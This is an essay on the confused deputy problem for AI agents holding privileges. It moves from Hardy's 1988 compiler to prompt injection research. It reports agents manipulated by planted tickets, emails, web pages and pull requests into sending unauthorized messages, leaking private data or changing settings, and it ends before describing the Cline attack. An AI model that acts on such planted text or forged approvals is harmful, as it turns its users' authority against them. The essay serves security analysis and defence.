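# The confused deputy problem for obedient AI agents holding infrastructure privileges

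## The original confused deputy and its AI counterpart

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority for them, when they lack that authority themselves. They don't have to break into the program or steal a password. The program runs its code as written, with rights an administrator gave it on purpose, and the damage comes from it using those rights for the wrong person.

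The term "confused deputy" dates from 1988, and the first example was a compiler. Security researchers now apply the term to AI agents, which are language models run in a loop where they read their context, choose an action, and read the result. Some agents hold infrastructure privileges, meaning credentials that let them change computing, network or industrial systems on which other people depend. These agents also read text written by strangers as part of their work. The compiler is still a good introduction to the problem because every part of it is small enough to inspect.

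### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy told the story in *The Confused Deputy*, a short paper from October 1988. He called it "nearly true", with inessential details changed. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a FORTRAN compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers ran it by typing (SYSX)FORT and could name a file to receive debugging output. Later, the staff changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file name fixed inside the program. To permit this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in its home directory, SYSX.

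SYSX also held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing records. A user learned that name and entered it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the home files license, and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging text. Hardy doesn't say why the user did this, and the diagnosis doesn't depend on the motive.

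Hardy goes through the ways the compiler could have checked the filename, and none of them works. The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because sending output to another directory is useful. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX either, because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the debugging code, and some people with legitimate access to the directory might well want their output there. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL leaves the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and somebody would have to revise the compiler each time a new one was added.

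Hardy found it more troubling that the debugging code had been correct when it was written. It became wrong when somebody added the license for a different purpose, without touching that code. To notice the problem, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then it is not clear what they should have done. Meanwhile, the system's general rules for opening files kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, while adding restrictions broke programs that had worked.

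He attributes the problem to the compiler serving "two masters". It carried authority from both the customer who ran it and its license. It was supposed to use the license when writing statistics and the customer's rights when writing debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name. The compiler couldn't specify which authority it meant to use, so the operating system accepted whichever one sufficed.

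Tymshare's programmers first addressed this problem by adding a system call (a request from a program to the operating system) to "switch hats". The compiler could then select either its license or the customer's rights before it opened a file, and a request for (SYSX)BILL under the customer's rights would properly fail. This worked for the compiler, but some of the company's applications soon needed more than two authorities. The system also protected things other than files, by other mechanisms, and there was no obvious way to extend hat switching to them. The changes spread through the system.

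### Capabilities and ambient authority

Hardy had heard of capabilities before the incident and thought them "neat and tidy", but he was not convinced that anybody needed them until the billing file was lost.

A principal is a person or system for whom a program acts and whose rights should govern the action. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, describes the principal as the entity that receives authorizations and is accountable for their use. Authority is the power to carry out an action on a resource, whether or not anyone wants the action. The compiler had two principals, the customer and Tymshare, and drew authority from both.

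Mainstream operating systems mostly record authority in access control lists, in which each file has a list of the principals who may use it. A program asks for a file by name, and the system checks the list and allows or refuses the request. The program never states which right it is relying on. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone who qualifies. The home files license worked this way, applying to every file the compiler opened in SYSX, including one that a stranger had chosen.

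A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. (The term here is unrelated to an AI model's skill.) In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability to the statistics file and uses it only for statistics. The customer gives the compiler a capability, rather than a filename, for the file where the debugging output should go, and the compiler uses it to write that output. A customer who has no right to write to the billing file has no capability to it, so he cannot direct the compiler to write there.

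Unix has something similar in the file descriptor, a handle that a program receives when it opens a file and that another program cannot simply guess. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, rework the compiler example so that a small launcher program with little authority of its own opens the debugging file and passes the open handle to the compiler, which never receives a file name that it could misuse.

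Miller and colleagues explain that the trick works because access-list systems separate the name of a resource from the right to use it. At Tymshare, the customer supplied the name, the company supplied the right, and the compiler combined them. If the name and the right are inseparable, a person cannot direct a deputy to a resource he has no right to use. They add that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that nobody can confuse, but that a careless programmer can still write one that tries every permission it holds until one works.

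There is also a gap that careful programming with capabilities does not close, and it matters a good deal for AI agents. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program that is free of such attacks. Take any memory location that an attacker would like to overwrite. The program is safe if, for every such location, at least one of two things is true:

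1. The final value in the location is the same whatever the attacker does.
2. The attacker could have written that final value directly, with his own authority.

Suppose a privileged program copies the contents of location *r′* into location *r*, and an attacker may write to *r′* but not to *r*. Whatever value he puts in *r′* ends up in *r*, so he controls the final value of *r* even though he could not have written it himself. Both conditions fail, yet the program has not broken any rule about capabilities. It rightly held its capability to *r* from the start, and the attacker chose only the value it wrote, not the location. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the web server passes them to a database that trusts it.

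Capabilities therefore stop attacks in which the attacker names the target, as the Tymshare user did, but not attacks in which the attacker influences what a deputy does to a target it legitimately controls. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities can prevent both kinds, but only under restrictions that bar privileged code from holding the sensitive references. They concede that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking where every value came from, including values that only affected which branch of the program ran, does work in general, at least in their small formal language.

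### The agent's loop

An AI agent is more complex than a compiler, but its basic cycle is short. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. Ordinary software called the harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and argument values. If the response is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message, and a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

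Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of the loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's next action and $f$ is the language model. The action depends on the user's prompt $p$, the trajectory $Tr_{t-1}$ (every earlier action and its result), and the memory $M_t$ that persists between tasks. A web page that the agent fetched three steps ago is part of the trajectory, so the model conditions on it as well as on the user's prompt when choosing the next action.

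The model only produces text. The harness, or a tool server behind it, acts on that text, and to do so it needs a credential such as a password, a token, or a service account (a login that belongs to software rather than a person). Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that four different parties can now request the task, choose the action, hold the credential, and receive and judge the resulting request. At Tymshare, the compiler and the operating system covered three of these roles between them, and even that division was enough to obscure whose authority the compiler was using.

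Agents also tend to accumulate ambient authority. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security vendor's argument for bringing capabilities back, gives the example of an agent connected to a file system, a database, an email account and a command shell. The agent has the combined authority of all four at every step of every task. If text in an email leads the model to request a shell command, the command runs, because the usual set-up doesn't restrict requests that began in an email to the email tools. Semgrep has a proposal to promote, but its description of the default fits the loop Bolin describes, in which the model receives the whole list of tools on each pass.

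### An invented example: the water utility

In a hypothetical case, a water utility runs an operations agent that reads maintenance tickets, supplier manuals and pump logs. The agent acts through one service account, which lets it restart servers and change tank-level setpoints (the water levels that automatic controls try to hold) at stations A, B and C. A contractor is allowed to file tickets about station B but not to change anything there or at any other station.

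Suppose that the engineer on duty, who is entitled to change setpoints, asks the agent to deal with the open tickets for station B. The loop runs like this:

1. The harness assembles the context from the utility's standing instructions, the list of tools and the engineer's request.
2. The model produces a tool call to fetch the tickets. The harness executes it and appends their text to the context, the contractor's ticket included.
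3. The model reads the longer context and produces another tool call, this time to set the tank level at station B to a new value.
4. The harness sends the command to the control system under the service account. The control system checks that account, finds that it may change setpoints at B, and makes the change.
5. The confirmation goes back into the context, and the model reports to the engineer that the work is complete.

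The agent is doing its job if the new value was a sensible response to a real fault. But if the contractor wrote the ticket to get that value set, the agent has made a setpoint change for him that he isn't allowed to make, and steps 4 and 5 look the same in both cases.

The service account corresponds to the home files license. The utility granted it for good reasons, but it covers more than any single task requires, just as the license gave the compiler access to all of SYSX when it needed only one file there. A command for station A or C would also have gone through, though the engineer had asked only about B.

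Hardy's remedy would help with that part. For this task, the utility could give the agent a capability only for the setpoint at station B, which would put A and C out of reach. The value at B would still be exposed, because the agent would rightly be able to change it and the contractor's ticket could still influence the number. This is equivalent to the copying program from Rajani and colleagues, with the ticket as *r′* and the setpoint as *r*.

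The utility also cannot forbid tickets any influence, because it collects them so that they will affect what happens at the stations. Rajani and colleagues met the same difficulty with the compiler, whose users properly influence the billing file because the bill depends on the source code they submit. Their definition therefore lets a programmer mark code as "endorsed", meaning that it acts on outside input on purpose and within limits that somebody has thought about. Those limits are easy to write down for a billing formula, but not for "deal with the open tickets".

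### Two uses of the term

Papers on AI agents apply "confused deputy" to two different situations, and the obvious fix for one of them does not touch the other.

In one situation, a user who has logged in properly asks the agent for something he isn't allowed to access himself. Siu and colleagues reserve the term "confused deputy" for this situation. In their example, an employee without permission to read the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent has that permission for administrative work, and it runs the query. Hardy's story also fits, since the Tymshare customer was a legitimate user of the compiler and instructed it directly. The equivalent at the water utility would be the contractor opening a chat with the agent and asking it to raise the level at station B.

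The user can also be another AI agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks the necessary permission and asks a second agent to act for it. The second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. According to the same paper, language models are especially prone to accepting such requests because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

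In the other situation, the attacker never speaks to the agent, but writes something that the agent will read while working for somebody else. The contractor's ticket at the utility is an example. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the confused deputy as an agent that injected content manipulates into using its legitimate authority toward the attacker's goal, and sums it up as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *DelegateGuard* (2026) likewise describes the classic problem as now arising through content that the agent was supposed to read.

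Siu and colleagues classify this separately, as indirect prompt injection, which requires both that the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. The second condition is needed because agents routinely and legitimately follow instructions from unauthenticated sources. For example, an agent helping someone cook may take an oven temperature from a recipe on an unknown website.

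A broader definition covers both situations. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) counts a program *D* as a confused deputy for a user *U* when four things are true of some action on some resource:

1. *U* does not have the privilege to perform the action.
2. *D* does have it.
3. *U* sends *D* a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, *D* performs the action.

The paper illustrates this with Hardy's compiler. The contractor in the chat window clearly fits. The contractor's ticket also fits if planting text where an agent will find it counts as sending a request, which seems fair when he wrote the text for that purpose.

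The two situations differ in the information a permission check needs. For the salary query, Siu and colleagues hold that the agent should act with the user's permissions and not its own. A system that looked up the employee's rights before running the query would refuse it, and the same lookup would lead it to refuse the contractor's request in the chat window. In the ticket case, the user is the engineer, who may change the setpoint at station B, so the lookup succeeds and the command goes through. To refuse the command because the contractor lacks that right, the check would need information showing that the contractor's ticket had prompted it.

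That knowledge is hard to get. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar path through an agent that summarizes invoices. A message in the inbox requests a payment, and a sub-agent makes it with a valid credential. The service that receives the call can verify the caller but can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. Hardy's compiler at least received the name of the debugging file separately, so its programmers could tell which part of the input came from the customer. A language model receives the engineer's request and the contractor's ticket as one stretch of text. For this reason, David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

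## Why following instructions faithfully makes an agent exploitable

Developers train language models to follow instructions, because an agent that ignored them would be useless. The same training makes an agent exploitable, and the argument for this takes only a few steps:

1. The agent learns what its principals want by reading text.
2. Text that other people wrote reaches the model in the same stream of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and produces).
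3. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the principals' text and everyone else's.
4. The agent's credentials work for any tool call the model produces, whichever text led to it.
5. So anyone who can write to the stream has a chance of using the agent's authority.

The conclusion is only that an attack might succeed, because the argument doesn't show that any particular attack will. Most of the steps describe the agent's loop, and only the claim about the missing boundary needs evidence.

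### The missing boundary

The harness labels each part of the text it assembles as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to use tool output as information without obeying it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally track those labels. They built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whose text it is processing. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled user-style text as tool output. If the models relied on the labels, the probes should have stopped classing this text as the user's, but across four models they still gave it a 76–88% probability of being user text.

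The models' confusion of roles also affected their behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probes rated the planted command least like user text, and 70% when they rated it most like user text. The models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate the roles better.

David C warns that the resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection misleads security professionals into expecting a similar remedy. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes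 this difference to grammar. SQL's grammar lets a parser tell code from data, but natural language has no grammar that marks a sentence as an order to the model reading it.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that the gap is unavoidable. Suppose that an ideal observer looks at one of the model's internal representations and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely beforehand, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

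$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\bigr)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. A distance of 0.9 would leave an error rate of 5%. Only complete separation brings it to zero, and the initial representations of words cannot be completely separate, because the word "the" has the same vector whoever wrote it.

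The choice of action depends mainly on the later representations, which take account of context. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in those representations but do not prove it. Under that assumption, their theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often a model will go wrong. The theorem also does not cover designs that process the two kinds of text separately, or designs that enforce a boundary outside the model by having other software decide whether a tool call may proceed.

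### A purpose formed from the wrong person's words

Each file write by Hardy's compiler had a specific purpose, but the compiler had, in Hardy's words, "no way of expressing these intents" until the programmers added one.

A language model can state its purpose at any length. If the water utility's agent had the compiler's system call for choosing an authority, it would state that it was changing the setpoint at station B on the engineer's behalf. The control system would accept this because the engineer is allowed to change that setpoint. But the agent would have taken the purpose from the contractor's ticket. *Silent Egress* (2026) similarly distinguishes the traditional problem, where it is unclear which principal the deputy serves, from this one, where it is unclear what the principal intended.

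*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an experiment that shows a model forming a purpose this way. An email assistant worked for a user who had not authorized it to send anything. A second model played the attacker and revised an incoming email up to 15 times in each of three runs. The attack counted as successful if the assistant sent an email in any run. That happened in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails that the attacker had not refined.

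In one scenario, the assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged the unrefined version of the attacker's email as a prompt injection. The refined version contained a forged approval from the user, which gave the assistant a clear and defensible purpose for sending the message. The assistant reasoned that the user had "explicitly stated" her permission, and sent it.

### Good values and large privileges

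An agent can be exploited even if its values are good. Suppose the utility's agent wants only safe water and whatever the engineer wants. The contractor writes that the tank at station B will run dry overnight unless somebody raises its setpoint. If this is true, a well-meaning agent should act, and the more it cares about the water supply, the stronger its reason to act. So if the contractor can make the agent believe a false warning, he can get it to raise the setpoint without changing what it wants.

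Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried to isolate this kind of pressure by telling their attacking model not to invent approvals and to rely on arguments such as the harm inaction would do to the user. The attacks succeeded in 79.0% of cases against an assistant running on GPT-5.2 but rarely against one running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers treat the result as qualitative because the attacking model kept hinting that the user had agreed. The contrast between the assistants still suggests that training can make such appeals less effective, even though they address motives that nobody would want to train away.

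Training affects how likely an attack is to succeed, but the harm a successful attack can do depends on the agent's privileges. David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. A chatbot with no tools can give a bad answer, but a contractor who can steer the utility's agent could, at worst, do everything its service account allows, when previously he could only file tickets.

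*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, made the same point. Fogel added that lists of pre-approved commands had made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. According to TechInformed, joint guidance from six national cyber security agencies also warns that agents with excessive privileges can make a single compromise more damaging.

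Surapani and colleagues describe untrusted content as borrowing the user's authority. They point out that strangers can reach an agent through a tool it has permission to use, as they can through the utility's ticket database. A sound decision about a tool call would therefore need records of who delegated authority to whom and where the text that prompted the call came from.

### The formal account

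Siu and colleagues turn these two kinds of information into formal conditions. They begin with a source permission graph, $G = (S, R)$, where $S$ contains every source of information, including users, tools, files, websites and the agent itself. $R$ contains permissions, written as ordered pairs, where $(s_1, s_2) \in R$ means that $s_1$ may access or influence $s_2$. At any moment, some sources, such as a logged-in user, are authenticated and the rest are not.

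A confused deputy attack, in their narrow sense, occurs when an authenticated user starts a task, the agent accesses some target, and

$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R.$$

The formula flags a request when the user lacks permission for the target and the agent has it. The contractor's request in a chat window meets both conditions. The formula does not flag his ticket, because the user is then the engineer, who has permission.

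To cover cases like the ticket, Siu and colleagues define four properties that an action must have to be secure:

- **Task alignment:** the user's objective is one that the agent may pursue, and its actions so far serve that objective.
- **Action alignment:** the next action serves the objective too.
- **Source authorization:** the instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources.
- **Data isolation:** every source that contributed to the call's arguments has permission to send data to the call's destination.

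Checking these properties requires information that the agent's loop does not record, so the framework assumes ideal functions, called oracles, that supply it. One extracts the objective from the user's prompt, another determines whether the trajectory serves that objective, and a third, $H_a$, returns 1 if the next action serves it and 0 if not. The instruction attribution function $I$ identifies the inputs that acted as instructions for the action, and the source attribution function $\mathcal{L}$ traces each input to its source. An indirect prompt injection has occurred if $\mathcal{L}$ traces an input identified by $I$ to an unauthenticated source and $H_a = 0$.

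Now suppose the contractor's ticket is dishonest and the tank at station B needs no change. Task alignment still holds, because the agent's job is to deal with tickets and it has done nothing else. Action alignment fails for a judge who knows the tank's state, because the change serves none of the engineer's purposes, and this makes the ticket an indirect prompt injection. But a judge who has only the agent's context sees a reported fault and an action that addresses it, and returns $H_a = 1$.

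Under Siu and colleagues' combined definition of security, source authorization never blocks an action by itself. The definition excuses an unauthenticated source whenever $H_a = 1$, and action alignment already requires $H_a = 1$, so every action that passes the alignment test also qualifies for the exception. They need some such exception, or an agent couldn't take an oven temperature from a recipe. But it means that source authorization adds no protection here, even though the ticket acted as an instruction and the contractor is not an authenticated user of the agent.

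This doesn't fit one of their examples, in which text on a recipe website determines which of the user's payment cards is charged. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the task. The ticket is more like the payment card example than the oven temperature one, because the contractor is making a choice that belongs to someone else. Their combined formula would still allow the change if the judge believed the contractor.

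Data isolation blocks the dishonest ticket because the new level came from the contractor, who has no permission in the graph to influence the setpoint. It also blocks an honest ticket with a correct value, for the same reason. If the utility adds the missing permission so that honest tickets can take effect, dishonest ones can too.

### Why nobody can compute the attribution function exactly

Everything above assumes that $I$ can report which input prompted the action. Siu and colleagues call this an open interpretability problem, and a look inside the model shows why. At each layer, the model updates its representation at a given position by adding up contributions from the text it has read. Pant and colleagues split that sum into trusted positions $T$ and untrusted positions $U$. Leaving out the layer numbers,

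$$\tilde{h}_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j .$$

Here $h_j$ is the representation at position $j$, $W_V$ is a matrix learned in training, and $\alpha_{cj}$ is the attention weight, which sets how much position $j$ contributes to position $c$. The result is a single vector with no record of which part came from which source. The next layer mixes these vectors again. By the time the model produces a tool call, it has mixed the engineer's request and the contractor's ticket many times.

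Siu and colleagues consider attention weights only a rough guide to which instructions a model followed. They think asking the model is more promising, though it may give a rationalization that has little to do with what actually caused its behavior.

Another problem is that the definition counts an input as an instruction if it caused the action, so nobody can identify the instructions without first working out which inputs caused the action. The function returns only a yes or no for each input, even though inputs can influence an action to different degrees. In the station B case, the engineer's request and the ticket caused the change together. Removing either one and rerunning the agent would probably make the tool call disappear. An honest ticket would give the same result, so even a perfect account of causes would not distinguish the attack from ordinary work. It would show that the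 contractor influenced the change, but someone would still have to decide whether his influence was proper.

### The intent-following objection

A natural objection is that the agent in these examples isn't faithful enough. The engineer never wanted a contractor to choose tank levels, and an agent that followed the engineer's intent rather than any order in its context would have ignored the contractor. On this view, models that are better at following intent will solve the problem.

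The objection is right about a large class of attacks. If a ticket orders something unrelated to maintaining station B, the agent needs only to understand the engineer's intent to reject it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also found that clearer intent helps. They wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague requested both an internal action that the user had authorized and a message to an outsider that the user had not authorized. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external communication required approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

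But that improvement required the user to state the boundary, and people usually delegate loosely. "Deal with the open tickets" doesn't settle whether the agent may change a setpoint because a contractor recommends it, and the engineer may never have considered the question. In another of their experiments, a user delegated a range of actions without listing what was excluded, and a sender later requested something outside that range. With no previous exchanges to learn from, three models carried out the request in 29.9% to 36.2% of 300 scenarios. After a history of legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to about 24% for the other two. These tests involved no attacker. The models were filling gaps in the user's instructions, and an attacker can write messages that influence how those gaps are filled. A history of exchanges doesn't fully solve the problem either,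 since someone who shapes the early ones can change what the agent treats as permitted.

OpenAI advises users to give explicit instructions rather than broad ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. The advice is sensible, but it requires users to do the hard part of the job they wanted to delegate.

An agent also cannot follow its principal's intent by ignoring every instruction it finds in documents, because principals often want it to follow such instructions. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a tool result that tells the agent to enter a confirmation code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignores this fails the task. *ARGUS* (2026) uses the term "context-dependent" for such tasks, in which the user's prompt is ambiguous and the agent must work out what to do from what it reads. One defence it discusses chooses the permitted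 tools from the user's prompt alone. That works poorly when the prompt doesn't show which tools the job will need, as with the engineer's request.

Finally, the text may contain no order. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. An agent should pay if the approval is real and refuse if it isn't. Its user's intent is clear in both cases, but the agent doesn't know whether the approval is real.

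They prove a small theorem about this situation. Let $w^+$ be a state of the world in which an action is appropriate, and $w^-$ one in which it is inappropriate but an attacker has made everything look the same to the agent. Since the agent observes the same things in both states, it must act with the same probability $p$ in both. Therefore

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{acts in } w^-} + \underbrace{1 - p}_{\text{refuses in } w^+} = 1 .$$

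If the utility's agent acts on 90% of tickets like the contractor's and can't tell which are honest, it carries out 90% of the dishonest ones and refuses 10% of the honest ones. Getting better at following intent can't lower both error rates, because they always add up to 100%.

The mathematics is almost trivial, and the theorem applies only if such pairs of states exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say explicitly that it doesn't prove they do. At station B, the agent could tell the two states apart with a level gauge that the contractor can't tamper with, or by phoning somebody on site. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision. This seems likely, but it is an unproven prediction about how people will deploy agents.

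*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) observes that many current defences assume an injection arrives as an instruction, so a detector built on that assumption misses text that contains only a false claim. It also cites a test in which planted comments about a past audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models, so false claims do not always work. The security standard in Pant and colleagues' proof doesn't cover false claims either. It requires only that rewording or re-encoding a text, without changing its meaning, never changes what the model authorizes. A model could fully meet that standard and still raise the tank level because the contractor lied about a fault.

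The objection therefore applies only to attacks that pull the agent away from its task. Attacks that use actions within the task remain possible, and an infrastructure agent with broad duties can take many such actions.

### Whether the remaining risk is tolerable

David C calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but not this one. He thinks they can at best make attacks less likely or less damaging. He wants them to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards outside the model, and says a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also commends a simple rule from a social media discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Strictly applying this rule at the water utility would prevent the agent from changing any setpoint after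 reading the contractor's ticket. That would protect the agent from the contractor but leave it of little use to the engineer. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that the rule's author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

OpenAI agrees that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and likened it to scams on the web in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so the employer caps the refunds. According to the post, most known attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. For the others, a separate check looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party, and either blocks the transfer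 or asks the user to confirm it.

Siu and colleagues, along with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, favour checks that consider the user's task, the limits of the delegation and whether any claimed approval was given. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would train models on pairs of cases that look alike but differ in what the user has authorized, and have a separate system verify claims against outside records. These proposals answer part of David C's complaint, since verification does not depend on the model recognizing an attack. But somebody must still decide in advance which claims to verify, and Siu and colleagues warn that a language model judging whether an action serves the task may itself be unreliable under attack.

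The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading, and one important difference is that a swindler has to persuade each worker separately, while an attack on one model may work on many agents. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian refined emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tried them unchanged on other models. The emails succeeded in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and David C points out that an attacker who is still refining an attack may leave failed tool calls that a monitoring team can notice. Even so, a low success rate per attempt is much less reassuring when one success is enough.

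A shop can accept that because it has capped the refund and can budget for the losses. The utility could similarly program the controls at station B to reject any setpoint outside a safe range, whoever sends it. The contractor might then still get a level the engineer didn't want, but not one that empties the tank. Without such a limit, the utility relies on the model to be right every time.

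## Instructions hidden in documents, tickets and tool output

For an indirect prompt injection, an attacker needs somewhere to plant his instructions, and the agent needs a reason to read them.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the attack. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that applications had begun to feed language models search results, web pages and emails, so anyone who could write to those sources could attack the model through them. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would type to the model directly. An attacker can instead leave text on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, send it by email, or trick a user into pasting it. A short instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

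"Not What You've Signed Up For" tested hidden instructions on assistants built for the study on GPT-4, with mock tools for email, web pages and memory, and on two real products, Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot. In one test, an email made the assistant look up the user's contacts and forward the same email to them, so the attack could spread like a worm. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed similar text on a web page. The attack on Copilot was weaker, because instructions in the comments of an imported package lost much of their effect inside larger programs. These demonstrations showed that the attacks could work, but did not measure how often they would succeed.

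### Documents and email

Email is an easy channel for a stranger, who needs only an address. The agent reads the stranger's message when the user asks for an inbox summary, or when it processes new mail automatically. Google notes in describing its Workspace defences that an attack may not need any input from the user. If the model follows an instruction planted in the message, it might search the user's files or send a message under the user's login. It can then write the summary the user wanted without mentioning any of this.

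A user who opens the original document may still not see the planted instructions, because a browser displays only part of a page's code, while an agent may receive all of it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched more than a billion web addresses for such instructions, and about 70% of those they found were in parts of the page that browsers don't display.

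Some products ask the user for permission before the agent acts, but this is not a dependable safeguard. In August 2026, Notebookcheck reported that the security company Zenity had demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers, which act on websites where the user is already logged in. The attack on Claude worked even in the mode that asks for permission first. Zenity's Stav Cohen advises users to assume that an attacker will hijack the agent, and to remove any access it doesn't need.

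An attacker can sometimes avoid writing instructions. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes July 2026 research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it doesn't check whether the click is real, so any other extension in the same browser can fake the click and start a task. If the user has turned on the "Act without asking" mode, the extension reads the data silently. Training the model to resist planted text wouldn't fix this, because the error happens in ordinary software before the model reads anything.

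### Support tickets and code repositories

Companies want strangers to write to their ticket queues, so they can't treat a stranger's ticket as a sign of an attack. In 2025 a team called General Analysis showed what this can mean for an agent connected to a database. They used Supabase, a company that hosts databases, and its MCP server. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.)

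In one scenario, a customer files a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. Later, a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest tickets. The assistant uses a database role that bypasses row-level security, the rules that decide which rows each user may see (Willison, 2025). According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the instructions directed the agent to fetch private data and write it into a text field that the customer could see. The customer then read the stolen data in his own ticket.

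This was a demonstration on a database the team had set up, and nobody lost any data. The access rules would have stopped the customer if he had queried the database directly. Willison argues that a single connector gave the agent private data, a stranger's text and a way to send data back to that stranger. Supabase's developers later said they were working on clearer warnings, a model to detect injections, and permissions that would limit an agent to particular services and read-only access.

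*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports a July 2026 demonstration involving Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service where teams store and review code. The researchers hid instructions in a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for review. When a reviewer used an AI agent to examine it, the agent could retrieve sensitive information with the reviewer's permissions and without the reviewer's knowledge.

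### The Cline compromise

The Cline case went further, because somebody really did publish a tampered release. Cline is an open-source coding assistant that had recently celebrated five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to their GitHub repository to respond to new issues, which are public bug reports and requests. The security researcher Adnan Khan, who writes as adnanthekhan, found the flaw and described it in *Clinejection* (2026). An attack would go like this:

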